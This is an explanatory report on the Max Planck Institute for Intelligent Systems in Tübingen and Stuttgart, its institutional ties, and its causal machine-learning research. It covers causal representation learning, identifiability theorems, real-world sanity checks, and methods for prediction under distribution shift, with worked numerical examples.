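# The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems: causality and trustworthy machine learning

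## The institute, its partners and its case for causality

The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (MPI-IS) is a public research institute in south-western Germany, with about 600 people on two campuses. The Stuttgart campus studies the physical side of intelligent machines, including robotic materials, soft robots and the sense of touch. The Tübingen campus studies the theoretical and computational side, including machine learning, computer vision, control and the effects of AI on society. Bernhard Schölkopf, one of the institute's directors in Tübingen, argues that learning systems will be more reliable if they capture what causes what as well as correlations. Most machine learning finds correlations, which can stop holding when conditions change.

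### The institute and its departments

The Max Planck Society founded MPI-IS on 18 March 2011. The Society runs 84 institutes for basic research outside the German universities and is mostly publicly funded. MPI-IS grew out of the Max Planck Institute for Metals Research, founded in 1921, which helps explain why it has both materials scientists and machine-learning theorists. The Society's policy is to let leading researchers define their own topics, so directors largely set their departments' agendas.

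Four directors currently run the institute. In Stuttgart, Christoph Keplinger heads Robotic Materials and Katherine Kuchenbecker heads Haptic Intelligence. In Tübingen, Schölkopf heads Empirical Inference, the department behind the work on causality, and Moritz Hardt heads Social Foundations of Computation. Older lists also include Michael Black, a co-founder of the institute who led the computer-vision department Perceiving Systems. Black is now an emeritus director and a vice president at the game developer Epic Games, according to *Prof. Michael J. Black* from Cyber Valley, a regional alliance that began in 2016 and brings together research bodies and companies. The Max Planck Society's *Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Tübingen* still lists Perceiving Systems as a third Tübingen department. The institute also has a good number of independent research groups, each with its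 own leader and subject.

### The Tübingen AI Center and ELLIS

The Tübingen AI Center belongs to the University of Tübingen, which runs it in cooperation with MPI-IS. It started as a fixed-term project. In October 2018 Germany's research ministry picked Tübingen as one of four sites for new machine-learning centres, alongside Berlin, Dortmund and Munich, and granted it about 6.6 million euros for an initial four years, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen to host one of four new Competence Centers for Machine Learning* (2018). Its purpose from the start was robustness. The coordinator, the computational neuroscientist Matthias Bethge, said that people can still draw the right conclusion when conditions change, but machines frequently cannot. The announcement gave the example that slight pixelation can be enough to fool the software that keeps violent images off social media.

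The project became a permanent national centre, and its budget grew about twelvefold. Since 1 July 2022 the Center has received 20 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from the state of Baden-Württemberg, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *National Research Center for cutting-edge AI research in Tübingen celebrates inception* (2023). Although the Center is described as permanent, the governments' stated commitment to those sums runs until at least 2028. The Center now has 25 research groups and more than 300 scientists. In July 2026 the Tübingen AI Center (2026) announced Philipp Hennig, a university professor who works on probabilistic methods for computation, as a director. He leads the Center with Bethge, and Schölkopf is co-director.

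ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network with no single site. Researchers founded it in 2018 to keep top AI research in Europe, and it now has more than 40 units in 14 countries, 16 research programmes and a joint doctoral programme. Schölkopf was one of the founders (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, *Scientific Director Bernhard Schölkopf Joins UN Global AI Panel*, 2026).

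The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, which is separate from the ELLIS network, is a non-profit company that employs researchers in one town. It opened in 2023 as the first institute of its kind within ELLIS, with Schölkopf as scientific director. The Hector Foundation endowed it with 100 million euros and Baden-Württemberg added 25 million, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *First Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen gGmbH* (2023). The institute planned to recruit up to 15 principal investigators, senior researchers who each run a group. The first four arrived in autumn 2023: Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Wieland Brendel, Antonio Orvieto and Jonas Geiping.

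### Whose work is whose

These bodies share so many people that the affiliation line on a Tübingen paper is, by itself, a poor guide to which of them produced the work. Almost every principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute is also affiliated with MPI-IS, the AI Center or both, and Schölkopf holds a leading post at all three. When Maksym Andriushchenko, Maximilian Dax and Sahar Abdelnabi joined the ELLIS Institute in autumn 2025, they also became independent group leaders at MPI-IS and the AI Center (Tübingen AI Center, *New Principal Investigators join the ELLIS Institute Tübingen*, 2025). The official lists differ too. Geiping was in the ELLIS Institute's first cohort, but the AI Center's staff list gives MPI-IS as Geiping's home institution.

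The research group behind a paper is a better guide to its origins than the institute's name on it. Schölkopf's department, Empirical Inference, is responsible for causal inference. Hardt's department has its own director and programme. Andriushchenko, Abdelnabi and Geiping lead independent groups on the safety of AI systems, and their results are not products of the causality programme, even when they carry the institute's name. Bethge, Hennig and Matthias Hein are university professors. A few people hold positions in both places, including Georg Martius and Jakob Macke, who are professors at the university and senior research scientists in Schölkopf's department. Zurich affiliations are also common, partly because MPI-IS and ETH Zurich have run a joint doctoral programme, the Center for Learning Systems, since 2015.

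In 2026 some of the group leaders also founded companies. Andriushchenko and Hein founded Exponential Security Labs with Naman Deep Singh and Anselm Paulus. The company uses automated attackers and guards to secure AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser or a command line, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko Co-Founds Startup Exponential Security Labs*. Brendel, Martius and Gerard Pons-Moll founded Ontic Labs with Omid Taheri and Mikel Zhobro. It aims to build world models for robots. These models learn from large amounts of video how physical things behave. SPRIND, the German federal agency for disruptive innovation, is backing the company with up to 3 million euros, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Wieland Brendel Co-Founds Ontic Labs, Securing €3M SPRIND Funding for Physical AI* (2026).

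Schölkopf's own new venture, KE:SAI, is a non-profit open-science laboratory for self-driving and robotics. It launched in May 2026 with initial money from the Paris laboratory Kyutai. The Tübingen AI Center's *Kyutai and ELLIS Tübingen launch KE:SAI* lists Andreas Geiger and Kashyap Chitta as the other lead founders. None of this discredits anyone's research, but a leader of a group that publishes on the security of agents now also has a commercial interest in that security.

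### What a correlation leaves out

Schölkopf's department divides its subject into inductive learning and the inference of causal structure, according to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Empirical Inference*. Inductive learning means estimating models that work on new data from the same source as the old. Inferring causal structure makes it possible to predict what will happen when somebody acts. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021), a long paper setting out a research programme, gives the fullest explanation of why machine learning needs causal structure. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal is one of its co-authors.

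Inductive learning relies on the assumption that training data and later data are independent draws from the same distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). Given enough examples of inputs X and answers Y, some learning algorithms provably converge to the lowest error that any predictor of Y from X could reach, but this guarantee is lost without the i.i.d. assumption.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that was less accurate in clinics in Thailand because of local socio-economic factors. Using the model can also cause a shift. In another of their examples, a web shop recommends a laptop to someone looking for a laptop rucksack. People who buy one tend to own the other, and each purchase carries exactly as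 much information about the other. But people want the rucksack because they own a laptop, not the reverse, so the shopper presumably has one already. Recommending the laptop is an action that the shop had not yet taken when its records were collected.

An intervention is a change made to one variable or mechanism from outside, as in an experiment. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but closing them does not affect the weather. Similarly, stork numbers predict birth rates across European countries. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or something like economic development might drive both. Without further assumptions, no number of observations of these two variables can distinguish the three explanations, which differ only in what would happen if someone brought in more storks.

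To write such differences down, researchers use a structural causal model, a set of equations that give each variable as a function of its direct causes and random noise:

xᵢ := fᵢ(paᵢ, uᵢ), for i = 1, …, n

Here paᵢ stands for the causal parents of xᵢ, its direct causes in the model, and uᵢ is noise, independent from one variable to the next. The sign := marks an assignment, in which the right-hand side determines the left, so the equation can't be reversed. An intervention is defined as replacing one or more of these assignments and leaving the others unchanged. A hard intervention sets a variable to a constant, as when an experimenter fixes a dose. A soft intervention changes the function or the noise, so that the variable still responds to its causes but in a new way. A structural causal model therefore describes a family of distributions, one for each possible intervention, rather than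 the single distribution of an ordinary statistical model.

### Altitude and temperature

Schölkopf's standard example has two variables, the altitude A of a weather station and its average annual temperature T. They correlate because altitude affects temperature. A dataset from Austria and one from Switzerland would have different distributions of station altitude, P(A), and therefore different joint distributions, P(A, T). The conditional P(T | A) should be nearly the same in both, because it reflects the physics of mountain air.

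There are two ways to split the joint distribution into factors:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T)

Both splits are correct as algebra, but only the left-hand one has a part that stays the same in both countries. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a fifth of Austrian stations and half of Swiss stations are high up, and that in both countries 60 per cent of high stations and 20 per cent of low ones count as cold. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a cold station is a high one is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.16), or about 43 per cent, in Austria and 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10), or 75 per cent, in Switzerland. A model that learned in Austria to predict altitude from temperature would therefore be badly off in Switzerland, even though the physics is the same, while a model that learned to predict temperature from altitude would need no correction.

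The example also shows why a model must include the right variables. The same model would predict temperatures poorly in Norway, because latitude also affects temperature and the model leaves it out. Schölkopf and colleagues are therefore right to claim only that the conditional distribution may be close to invariant.

For n variables the causal split, or causal factorisation, is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | paᵢ)

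with one factor for each variable given its causal parents. Probability theory permits many other factorisations of the same distribution, for instance by conditioning each variable on all those that come later in some arbitrary order. Their factors mix several mechanisms together. In the causal factorisation each factor corresponds to one assignment in the structural causal model, which is to say to one process in the world.

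The department's central principle, independent causal mechanisms, holds that the processes generating the variables do not influence or inform one another. Changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged, so moving weather stations uphill does not alter the physics of air. Knowing one mechanism also doesn't help in working out another, so a map of the stations doesn't help in working out how temperature falls with height. The variables can still be strongly dependent, as altitude and temperature are. The idea is older than machine learning, and Schölkopf and colleagues trace versions of it to the economists Trygve Haavelmo and Herbert Simon.

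The principle has a testable consequence. Suppose X causes Y and the task is to predict Y from X. If the principle holds, P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so extra examples of X without their Y values should not improve the predictor. Such unlabelled examples may help when the task is to predict a cause from its effect. Schölkopf and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this pattern in data. The finding supports the principle, but it concerns when unlabelled data are useful, not whether a predictor is reliable in a new hospital or country.

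The principle leads to a further conjecture, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, which holds that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few of the causal factors. For example, if a finger holding up a cube moves, the cube falls. In a causal description, one thing changed and a second followed from it by an unchanged law, while in the camera image many pixels changed at once. The hypothesis allows for exceptions, and even the tendency it describes is not mathematically guaranteed.

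### The argument for transfer

Together, these ideas lead to a claim about transfer, which means using in one domain what a model learned in another. A domain is a setting, such as a hospital or a country, with its own data distribution. If two domains differ, at least one mechanism must differ between them. If mechanisms are independent, the others can stay the same, and if shifts are sparse, most of them will. A model that stores its knowledge in separate modules, one per mechanism, would then have to relearn only the modules that changed, and should need fewer new examples than a model without this separation, which might have to relearn everything.

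The same reasoning applies to choosing which inputs a predictor should use. In one example, a lender scores applicants on their current debt and their address. Applicants can raise their score by paying off debt, which probably makes them more likely to repay, or by moving to a richer neighbourhood, which probably does not. A score that uses only causes of repayment is harder to game.

Formally, the aim is a predictor g whose worst-case error is small:

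minimise over g: max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[loss(Y, g(X))]

The set 𝒫 contains every distribution that some allowed intervention could produce. Instead of assuming that data are i.i.d., this approach makes the weaker assumption that new data may follow a different distribution but come from mostly the same mechanisms. Researchers must specify which interventions are allowed, and training data cover only some of them. Schölkopf and colleagues concede that the additional error can be arbitrarily large when the training domains do not match the possible ones. Learning still requires varied data, but causal language lets researchers state how the data must vary.

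A harder problem is that the causal variables are usually not given. Altitude and temperature come as labelled columns, but a photograph is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel causes anything of interest. The paper therefore models an observation X as G(S₁, …, Sₙ), where G is an unknown function and the S's are latent variables, unobserved quantities that help generate the data. Causal representation learning aims to recover the S's and the relations between them from X alone. With i.i.d. data, infinitely many solutions fit equally well, and later identifiability theorems address what extra data or assumptions would single out the right one.

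The approach has done well where people have supplied the causal structure from what they already know, as in work by Schölkopf and colleagues on data from the Kepler space telescope. Kepler detected planets by the slight dimming of a star as a planet passed in front of it, but the telescope also introduced disturbances into the measurements. Stars light-years apart cannot affect one another, so any pattern their measurements share probably comes from the instrument and can be removed. A search using this method found 36 candidate planets, of which astronomers later confirmed 21.

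An obvious objection to the case for causality is that one huge model could learn to cope with changed conditions if it were trained on enough situations and interventions. Schölkopf and colleagues grant that, in the short term, bigger models trained on bigger datasets can often beat the benchmarks for such conditions. But they argue that nobody can check in advance whether the data were varied enough, and that if they were not, the worst-case error has no limit. They add that a learner that uses correct assumptions about the world should beat one that ignores them. Both points are sound but limited. The first also applies to causal methods, which need suitably varied data too, and the second holds only if the assumptions are in fact correct.

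The paper argues for a research programme but does not claim to have carried it out. It says that there is no consensus on which aspects of data reveal causal relations, that existing benchmarks may be unfit to test for them, and that scalable algorithms are often lacking even for the cases that are understood. It leaves to future work the task of finding "compelling evidence" that causal representations transfer better than ordinary statistical ones on real-world problems. A later study looked for closely related evidence on 16 prediction tasks, using predictors built on causal inputs.

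## Theorems on recovering causal variables from raw data

Most papers on causal representation learning, the goal that Schölkopf and colleagues set in 2021, write the problem as x = f(z), where x is the raw data, z is the list of latent causal variables, and f is the mixing function that turns z into x. Both f and z are unknown, and the problem may not have a single answer. The model is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine the latent variables, up to harmless changes such as relabelling or rescaling. Schölkopf's department has proved theorems about when this holds, mostly with university partners.

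### Why data alone do not settle the answer

Take two latent variables, z₁ and z₂, that are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. On a scatter plot they form a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

w₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The rotated cloud looks exactly like the original, so w₁ and w₂ are also independent standard normals, but each mixes both true variables. If z₁ is the size of an object and z₂ its brightness, w₂ is something like "larger and brighter". A model can produce the same photographs from w by undoing the rotation and then applying f. Someone who has only the photographs, however many, cannot tell which pair is true.

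The same problem arises for other smooth distributions of independent variables. One can stretch each variable until it is normal, rotate, and then undo the stretching, which mixes the variables but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals, can still recover the original variables if f is linear and at most one variable is normal, but not if f may be any smooth invertible function.

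*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) describes a further difficulty that arises when the variables are causally related. In the weather-station example, a model could use altitude and the other local influences on temperature as its two variables, and include altitude's effect on temperature in f. This model would fit the data equally well, but its causal graph (the diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect) would have no arrows.

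In the late 2010s many researchers nonetheless tried to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each underlying factor, such as colour or position, has its own variable, from unlabelled images. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues at ETH Zurich, MPI-IS and Google proved that this is impossible in general in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). They showed that for any two or more independent latent variables, infinitely many transformations leave the distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. A follow-up, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), notes that the result holds even for an infinite sample.

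Real images might still have some structure that leads an algorithm to the right answer, so Locatello and colleagues also ran a large experiment. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets, and repeated each setting with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices made in training. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and settings together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. The team also could not find a way to pick out the good models without labels. Settings that had scored well on one data set beat or matched a random choice on another in about 59 per cent of trials, which is not much better than chance.

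Locatello and colleagues also found no reliable sign that better-disentangled representations let a classifier learn from fewer examples. This is weaker evidence than the theorem because, as they note, the methods had not disentangled reliably.

### Restricting the mixing function

One solution is to keep the same data and rule out some mixing functions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) bases its restriction on the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In its example, several people talk at once at a party while microphones record the mixture. Where a speaker stands affects how that voice reaches the microphones, and speakers do not normally fine-tune their positions to one another.

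In mathematical terms, each speaker's influence is a column of the Jacobian J of f, the table of partial derivatives that gives the change in each observation when one latent variable changes slightly. Two directions picked at random in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Gresele and colleagues therefore require the columns to be orthogonal, and they measure any departure from this with a quantity they call the contrast:

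c(f, z) = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂zᵢ‖ − log |det J(z)|

The determinant is the volume of a box whose edges are the columns, and the product of the column lengths is the volume the box would have if its edges met at right angles. A slanted box has less volume than an upright one with the same edge lengths, so the contrast is never negative, and it is zero only when the columns are orthogonal. If the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), their lengths are 1 and √2 and the determinant is 1, so the contrast is log √2, or about 0.35. The columns (1, 0) and (0, 2) are orthogonal, so their contrast is zero.

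This requirement excludes some well-known false solutions. One is a standard construction that converts any observations into independent, uniformly distributed variables. Gresele and colleagues proved that its contrast is always positive if the observed variables depend on one another. They also excluded most cases of the stretch-and-rotate trick, but only when the true f preserves angles and the rotation mixes at least one variable that is not normally distributed.

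Those conditions matter because the two-variable example fails them. Suppose f is the identity, so that x = z. The false model's mixing function is then a rotation, whose columns are orthogonal, so its contrast is zero. The contrast can therefore rule out families of wrong answers and still leave others. The department's summary in *Causal Representation Learning* uses the term "partial identifiability" for this class of functions.

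It is also unclear how often real cameras and microphones come close to meeting the requirement. In simulations, adding the contrast to the training objective improved recovery, but the simulated functions met the requirement by design. When the team used random neural networks as mixing functions, the contrast of the true function grew with the number of layers, although the false solutions typically had an even higher contrast. In *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023) extended the idea from data with as many observations as latent variables to data with more observations, as in photographs, and found that it still excludes several kinds of false solution.

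### Learning from interventions

Interventions do solve the two-variable example. Suppose an intervention on z₁ raises its variance from 1 to 4. In the true coordinates, the variance of z₂ is still 1 and the covariance is still 0. In the rotated coordinates w, both variances become (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 and the covariance becomes (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. A researcher who knows that the intervention affected only one variable can therefore rule out w, because both of its variables changed and became dependent.

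A similar comparison underlies the general proofs. The unknown f distorts probability densities, but in the same way before and after the intervention, so dividing one density by the other cancels the distortion. In the example this ratio is

½ exp(3z₁²/8) = ½ exp(3(w₁ + w₂)²/16)

The density ratio depends on z₁ alone, but on both w₁ and w₂. Researchers can in principle estimate this ratio from x, so they can test a proposed set of variables without knowing f. The intervention must change the density almost everywhere. If it leaves a region unchanged, a false model can mix the variables within that region, and researchers could not detect it.

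The strongest theorems require "perfect" interventions, which cut a variable off from its causal parents but leave it random. For the weather stations, that would mean setting temperatures at random, regardless of altitude. The number of interventions required depends on what the researcher already knows.

*Causal Component Analysis* (Liang, Kekić and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the researcher knows the causal graph and which variable each intervention targets. Ordinary data plus one perfect intervention per variable are enough to recover every variable up to its own rescaling, for any smooth invertible f. If one variable is not intervened on, the guarantee fails when that variable has a cause. If all the latent variables are independent, one fewer intervention is enough, which is why a single intervention suffices in the example with two normal variables. The guarantee is much weaker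 for imperfect interventions, which leave some influence from the parents in place. In a chain where z₁ causes z₂ and z₂ causes z₃, the recovered version of z₃ may mix all three variables.

Knowing the graph before the variables is a strong assumption, though it may be reasonable in computer vision, where people understand fairly well how a scene produces an image. Von Kügelgen and colleagues don't assume that the graph or the intervention targets are known, and they make no assumption about the form of the causal equations. They instead require two different perfect interventions on each variable. The researcher must also know which two data sets share a target, though not what that target is. This could happen when a laboratory runs the same experiment twice with a dial at different settings. They also assume that the number of latent variables is known, that f is invertible and free of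 noise, and that the effects of different causal paths do not exactly cancel.

Even when all these conditions hold, the result is weaker than the phrase "recovering the causal variables" might suggest, because the scale of each variable stays arbitrary. The recovered model therefore cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention, as von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge. It does preserve the strength of each causal link, as defined by a measure from information theory, which could help a scientist see which mechanism differs between two experiments.

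Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), from MPI-IS, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Chicago, restrict the latent variables instead in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*. They assume that the causal equations are linear with normally distributed noise, while f can be almost any invertible function. One perfect intervention per variable then suffices, even if the targets are unknown. They also give counterexamples showing that the kind of intervention matters. If every intervention changes only a variable's noise and not its response to its causes, any causal graph is compatible with the data.

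These results mostly assume that each intervention targets one variable, but real experiments are often less precise. Liang and colleagues show that enough interventions on a group of variables can separate that group from the rest, but may leave its members mixed together. In *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023), Simon Bing, Jakob Runge and their co-authors, who work outside the institute, show that such interventions can identify the individual variables, but only if f is linear and the interventions are hard.

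### Concepts from filtered data

Large collections of images and text rarely come with interventions, but people can filter them. For example, someone could start with photographs of all kinds of objects and select one set of dark red objects and another of small ones. In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) study what such sets would reveal.

A simple concept is defined as a direction a in the latent space. The concept's value for an observation is the inner product ⟨a, z⟩, so if a stands for redness, a larger value means a redder object. Filtering selects observations whose value is close to some target, with normally distributed error. Under these assumptions, n concepts are identifiable from n + 2 sufficiently varied data sets, including the unfiltered one. For every pair of concepts, at least one data set must be filtered on one and not the other,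 so that the two can be distinguished.

The theorem needs fewer data sets because it recovers only the concepts of interest, not the whole latent space. If the data have 1,000 latent dimensions and someone cares about five concepts, seven data sets are typically enough, while most earlier theorems would need about 1,000. But the result is also less causal, since it can recover a scale for redness but not what redness causes. Choosing photographs of red objects is not the same as painting objects red, and Rajendran and colleagues say explicitly that they do not treat z as the true mechanism that generated the data.

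Rajendran and colleagues also tried the idea on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an open language model. An existing technique makes a model more truthful by adding a fixed direction to its internal activations, and they adapted that direction to each question. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, was 25.7 per cent for the unmodified model, 28.8 per cent for the best earlier version of the technique and 29.5 per cent for the adapted version. The gain over the earlier technique is small, and the adapted version disturbed the model's ordinary predictions more. The experiment does not really test the theorem, because it assumes that the model represents truth as a direction. They call it a proof of concept, which seems fair.

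### From theorems to working methods

An identifiability theorem describes what unlimited data would determine, but gives little indication of how much data is enough. Buchholz and colleagues leave that question to future work, along with what happens when their assumptions are slightly wrong. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) gives a guarantee for finite samples, but for a later step. It assumes that a causal method has already learned a set of variables, and uses a few labelled examples to match them to named concepts.

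Even when a theorem guarantees a unique answer, an algorithm may not find it. Buchholz and colleagues designed an algorithm that trains a neural network to tell ordinary data from data collected under each intervention. The form of the network's last layer pushes it towards the true variables. The algorithm often failed to find the best solution when the interventions did not shift a variable's mean, even though the theorem still guaranteed that there was only one. With mean shifts, it did well on simulated data. On nonlinear problems, including computer-drawn pictures of balls, its mean correlation coefficient was between 0.87 and 0.99. This coefficient measures how closely the recovered variables track the true ones and has a maximum of 1.

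Those problems were built to fit the theory, or nearly fit it. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (Gamella, Bing and Runge, 2025) reports a harder test from outside the institute, by researchers at ETH Zurich and universities in Berlin, Potsdam and Dresden. They used a light tunnel, a closed chamber with a coloured light source at one end, a camera, and two rotating polarising filters. The five latent variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set these themselves, so they knew the right answer. An ordinary network trained with labels could recover all five settings from the images, which shows that the images contain the necessary information.

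The algorithm from Buchholz and colleagues scored 0.285 on 60,000 real images and produced very different causal graphs across five runs. It scored 0.891 on simulated images made from the same settings. The real images differ mainly in their noise. The light source flickers, the sensors add errors, and the filter angles change how much these disturbances matter. The theory can handle noise that is simply added to the image, but the tunnel's noise is more complicated. Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise in the mixing process, and the comparison supports that conclusion.

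They also tested two methods from other families, one that combines several kinds of measurement and one for time series. Neither recovered all the settings, and both did about as badly on the simulated images, so noise can't be the whole explanation. Poor training or unsuitable network designs may be part of it, although the team searched widely for good training settings, reproduced earlier synthetic experiments and got help from some of the methods' developers.

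The tunnel experiments do not refute any theorem, because the real images break an assumption that the theorem needs. They also do not test whether real causal variables obey linear equations or come with convenient interventions, because the researchers generated the control settings to suit each method. But there is little reason to trust a method on hospital scans if it fails on five variables in a box. Gamella and colleagues argue that the field has worked mostly on weakening its theorems' assumptions, and that building robust software now matters just as much.

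Even with better software, checking the results would remain a problem. The control settings in the tunnel were correlated, so a representation could score well on one setting just by containing another. Locatello and colleagues had found a related problem in measuring disentanglement. One of their six metrics did not correlate with the others, and the agreement among the other five varied between data sets. All of these scores also require some knowledge of the true latent variables, which researchers lack when they need the method in practice.

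## Prediction under changed conditions: methods and a test on real data

Many prediction problems involve tables whose columns are already named variables, such as age, income or blood pressure, so the variables don't have to be recovered from pixels first. For these problems, the argument for causality implies that a predictor built on the target's causal parents should keep working when the domain changes. Schölkopf's department has developed methods from this idea. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024), from another department of the institute, tested the claim on 16 real prediction tasks and found no support for it.

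### Why causal parents are the cautious choice

If only the features change, the best way to predict the target Y from its causal parents stays the same, as with altitude and temperature. Researchers call a predictor invariant if it relies on a relation that stays the same in every domain.

Nastl and Hardt state that if interventions can set the features to any values, the causal predictor solves the worst-case problem that Schölkopf and colleagues posed. It is the "minimax" choice, meaning it has the smallest worst-case error. This guarantee holds only if the data include all the causal parents of Y, the mechanism that produces Y does not change, and the new domain results from an intervention on the features.

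A small example shows what the guarantee is worth. Let X be a cause of Y, and Z an effect of Y:

Y = X + U and Z = Y + V

X and U have variance 1, V has variance s, and all three are independent with mean 0. Y might be the severity of a disease and Z a reading from an instrument that is noisier in some hospitals than in others, so s differs between domains. Predicting Y with X leaves the error U, so the mean squared error is 1 in every domain. A model trained where s = 1 would use both features and predict (X + Z)/2. Its error is (U − V)/2, so its mean squared error is (1 + s)/4.

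| s in the new domain | Causal predictor, X | Model trained at s = 1 | Best predictor if s is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

The causal predictor has the lower error only when s is above 3. It is still the minimax choice, because any predictor that gives Z a nonzero weight b has a term b²s in its error, which is unbounded if s is. The last column comes from the predictor (sX + Z)/(s + 1), whose error is s/(s + 1). This is always below 1, so Z improves prediction in every domain if s is known. The causal predictor leaves out Z, which loses this improvement but keeps the error bounded for any s.

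An invariant predictor can sometimes use features besides the causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two causes of a disease and two symptoms, in which everything shifts by t except one symptom. A model that uses only the causes has an error of 1. Adding the stable symptom reduces the error to 1/2, whatever t is. A model with all four features has an error of 1/3 + t²/9, which is the lowest of the three until t reaches about 1.2.

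### Between the average and the worst case

Ordinary training pools the data from all domains and minimises the average error, which can leave some domains with very poor predictions. Minimising the worst-case error instead protects against domains that may never occur. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), Eastwood, Robey and colleagues propose a compromise that aims for low error in a chosen share of domains.

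Their method treats domains as random draws from a larger population, as if someone had picked hospitals from a national list. A predictor f has one error R(f) in each domain, so its errors form a distribution too. The user picks a probability α, and training looks for the predictor with the smallest t that satisfies

P(R(f) ≤ t) ≥ α

This minimises the median error across domains at α = 0.5 and the worst-case error at α = 1. In the example above, suppose that s is at most 4 in 90 per cent of domains. With α = 0.9, the best linear predictor is 0.8X + 0.2Z, whose error is 0.64 + 0.04s. Its error is at most 0.8 in those domains, and it does worse than the causal predictor only when s is above 9.

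The true distribution of errors is unknown, so the algorithm smooths the errors from the training domains into a curve that extends beyond the largest one. As α approaches 1, training gives more weight to differences in error between domains, until it produces a predictor with the same error in every domain. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this is the causal predictor if the model is linear, the causal predictor's error is the same across domains, and the domains are varied enough. In a simulation with the same structure as the example, the weight on the effect shrank towards zero.

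Eastwood and colleagues first tested the method on ColoredMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits in which the task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9. The dataset is built so that shape predicts the correct label 75 per cent of the time in every domain, while colour does so 80 or 90 per cent of the time in the two training domains but only 10 per cent of the time in the test domain. A model trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and scored 27.9 per cent. Quantile risk minimisation scored 71.4 per cent, close to the 72.1 per cent of a model given only grey digits. Two older methods did about as well. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which one classifier is best in every domain at once, scored 69.7 per cent. Risk extrapolation (REx), which penalises differences in error between domains, scored 71.6 per cent. All three methods did much worse without a first phase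 of ordinary training.

The results on natural data are more informative. iWildCam contains photographs of 182 animal species, and each camera is a domain. With α = 0.9, the average loss on 48 new cameras was 0.98, compared with 1.31 for ordinary training, and the loss at the 90th percentile of cameras fell from 2.73 to 1.81. On a set of molecules, ordinary training had a slightly better average loss, but α = 0.99 cut the worst loss from 16.04 to 7.16. (Two rival methods have identical percentile figures for the molecules and the animals, which looks like a copying error, so only the comparison with ordinary training is reliable.) On five standard image benchmarks, the average accuracy was 64.1 per cent, compared with 63.3 for ordinary training and 64.6 for CORAL, a rival method with no causal basis. The method's main advantage is in the bad cases, which its objective emphasises.

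### Putting unstable features to use

Quantile risk minimisation fixes the weight on an unstable feature before the model is applied to a new domain. Eastwood also worked on Stable Feature Boosting (*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, 2023), which adjusts that weight in the new domain without using any labels from it.

The algorithm first learns two groups of features from the training domains, a stable group and an unstable one, and trains an invariant predictor on the stable group. In the new domain this predictor guesses a label for every example. The guesses, known as pseudo-labels, contain mistakes, but the predictor is about as reliable as it was in training. The algorithm then trains a second classifier to predict the pseudo-labels from the unstable features, and corrects it for the mistakes. For two classes, 0 and 1, the correction is

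P(Y = 1 | Z) = [P(Ŷ = 1 | Z) + a₀ − 1] / (a₀ + a₁ − 1)

Here Z is the unstable features, Ŷ is the pseudo-label, and a₀ and a₁ are the shares of each class that get the right pseudo-label. The algorithm can estimate both shares from the stable predictor's probabilities if these are well calibrated, meaning that predictions of 70 per cent come true 70 per cent of the time.

If the pseudo-labels for the coloured digits are right 75 per cent of the time in each class, and 90 per cent of red digits in the test domain belong to class 1, then the share of red digits with pseudo-label 1 is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. This understates the link between red and class 1. The correction gives (0.70 + 0.75 − 1)/0.5 = 0.9, the true figure. The last step combines shape and colour by multiplying their odds and dividing by the overall odds of the class. If shape gives odds of 3 to 1 for class 1, colour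 gives 9 to 1, and the classes are equally common, the combined odds are 27 to 1.

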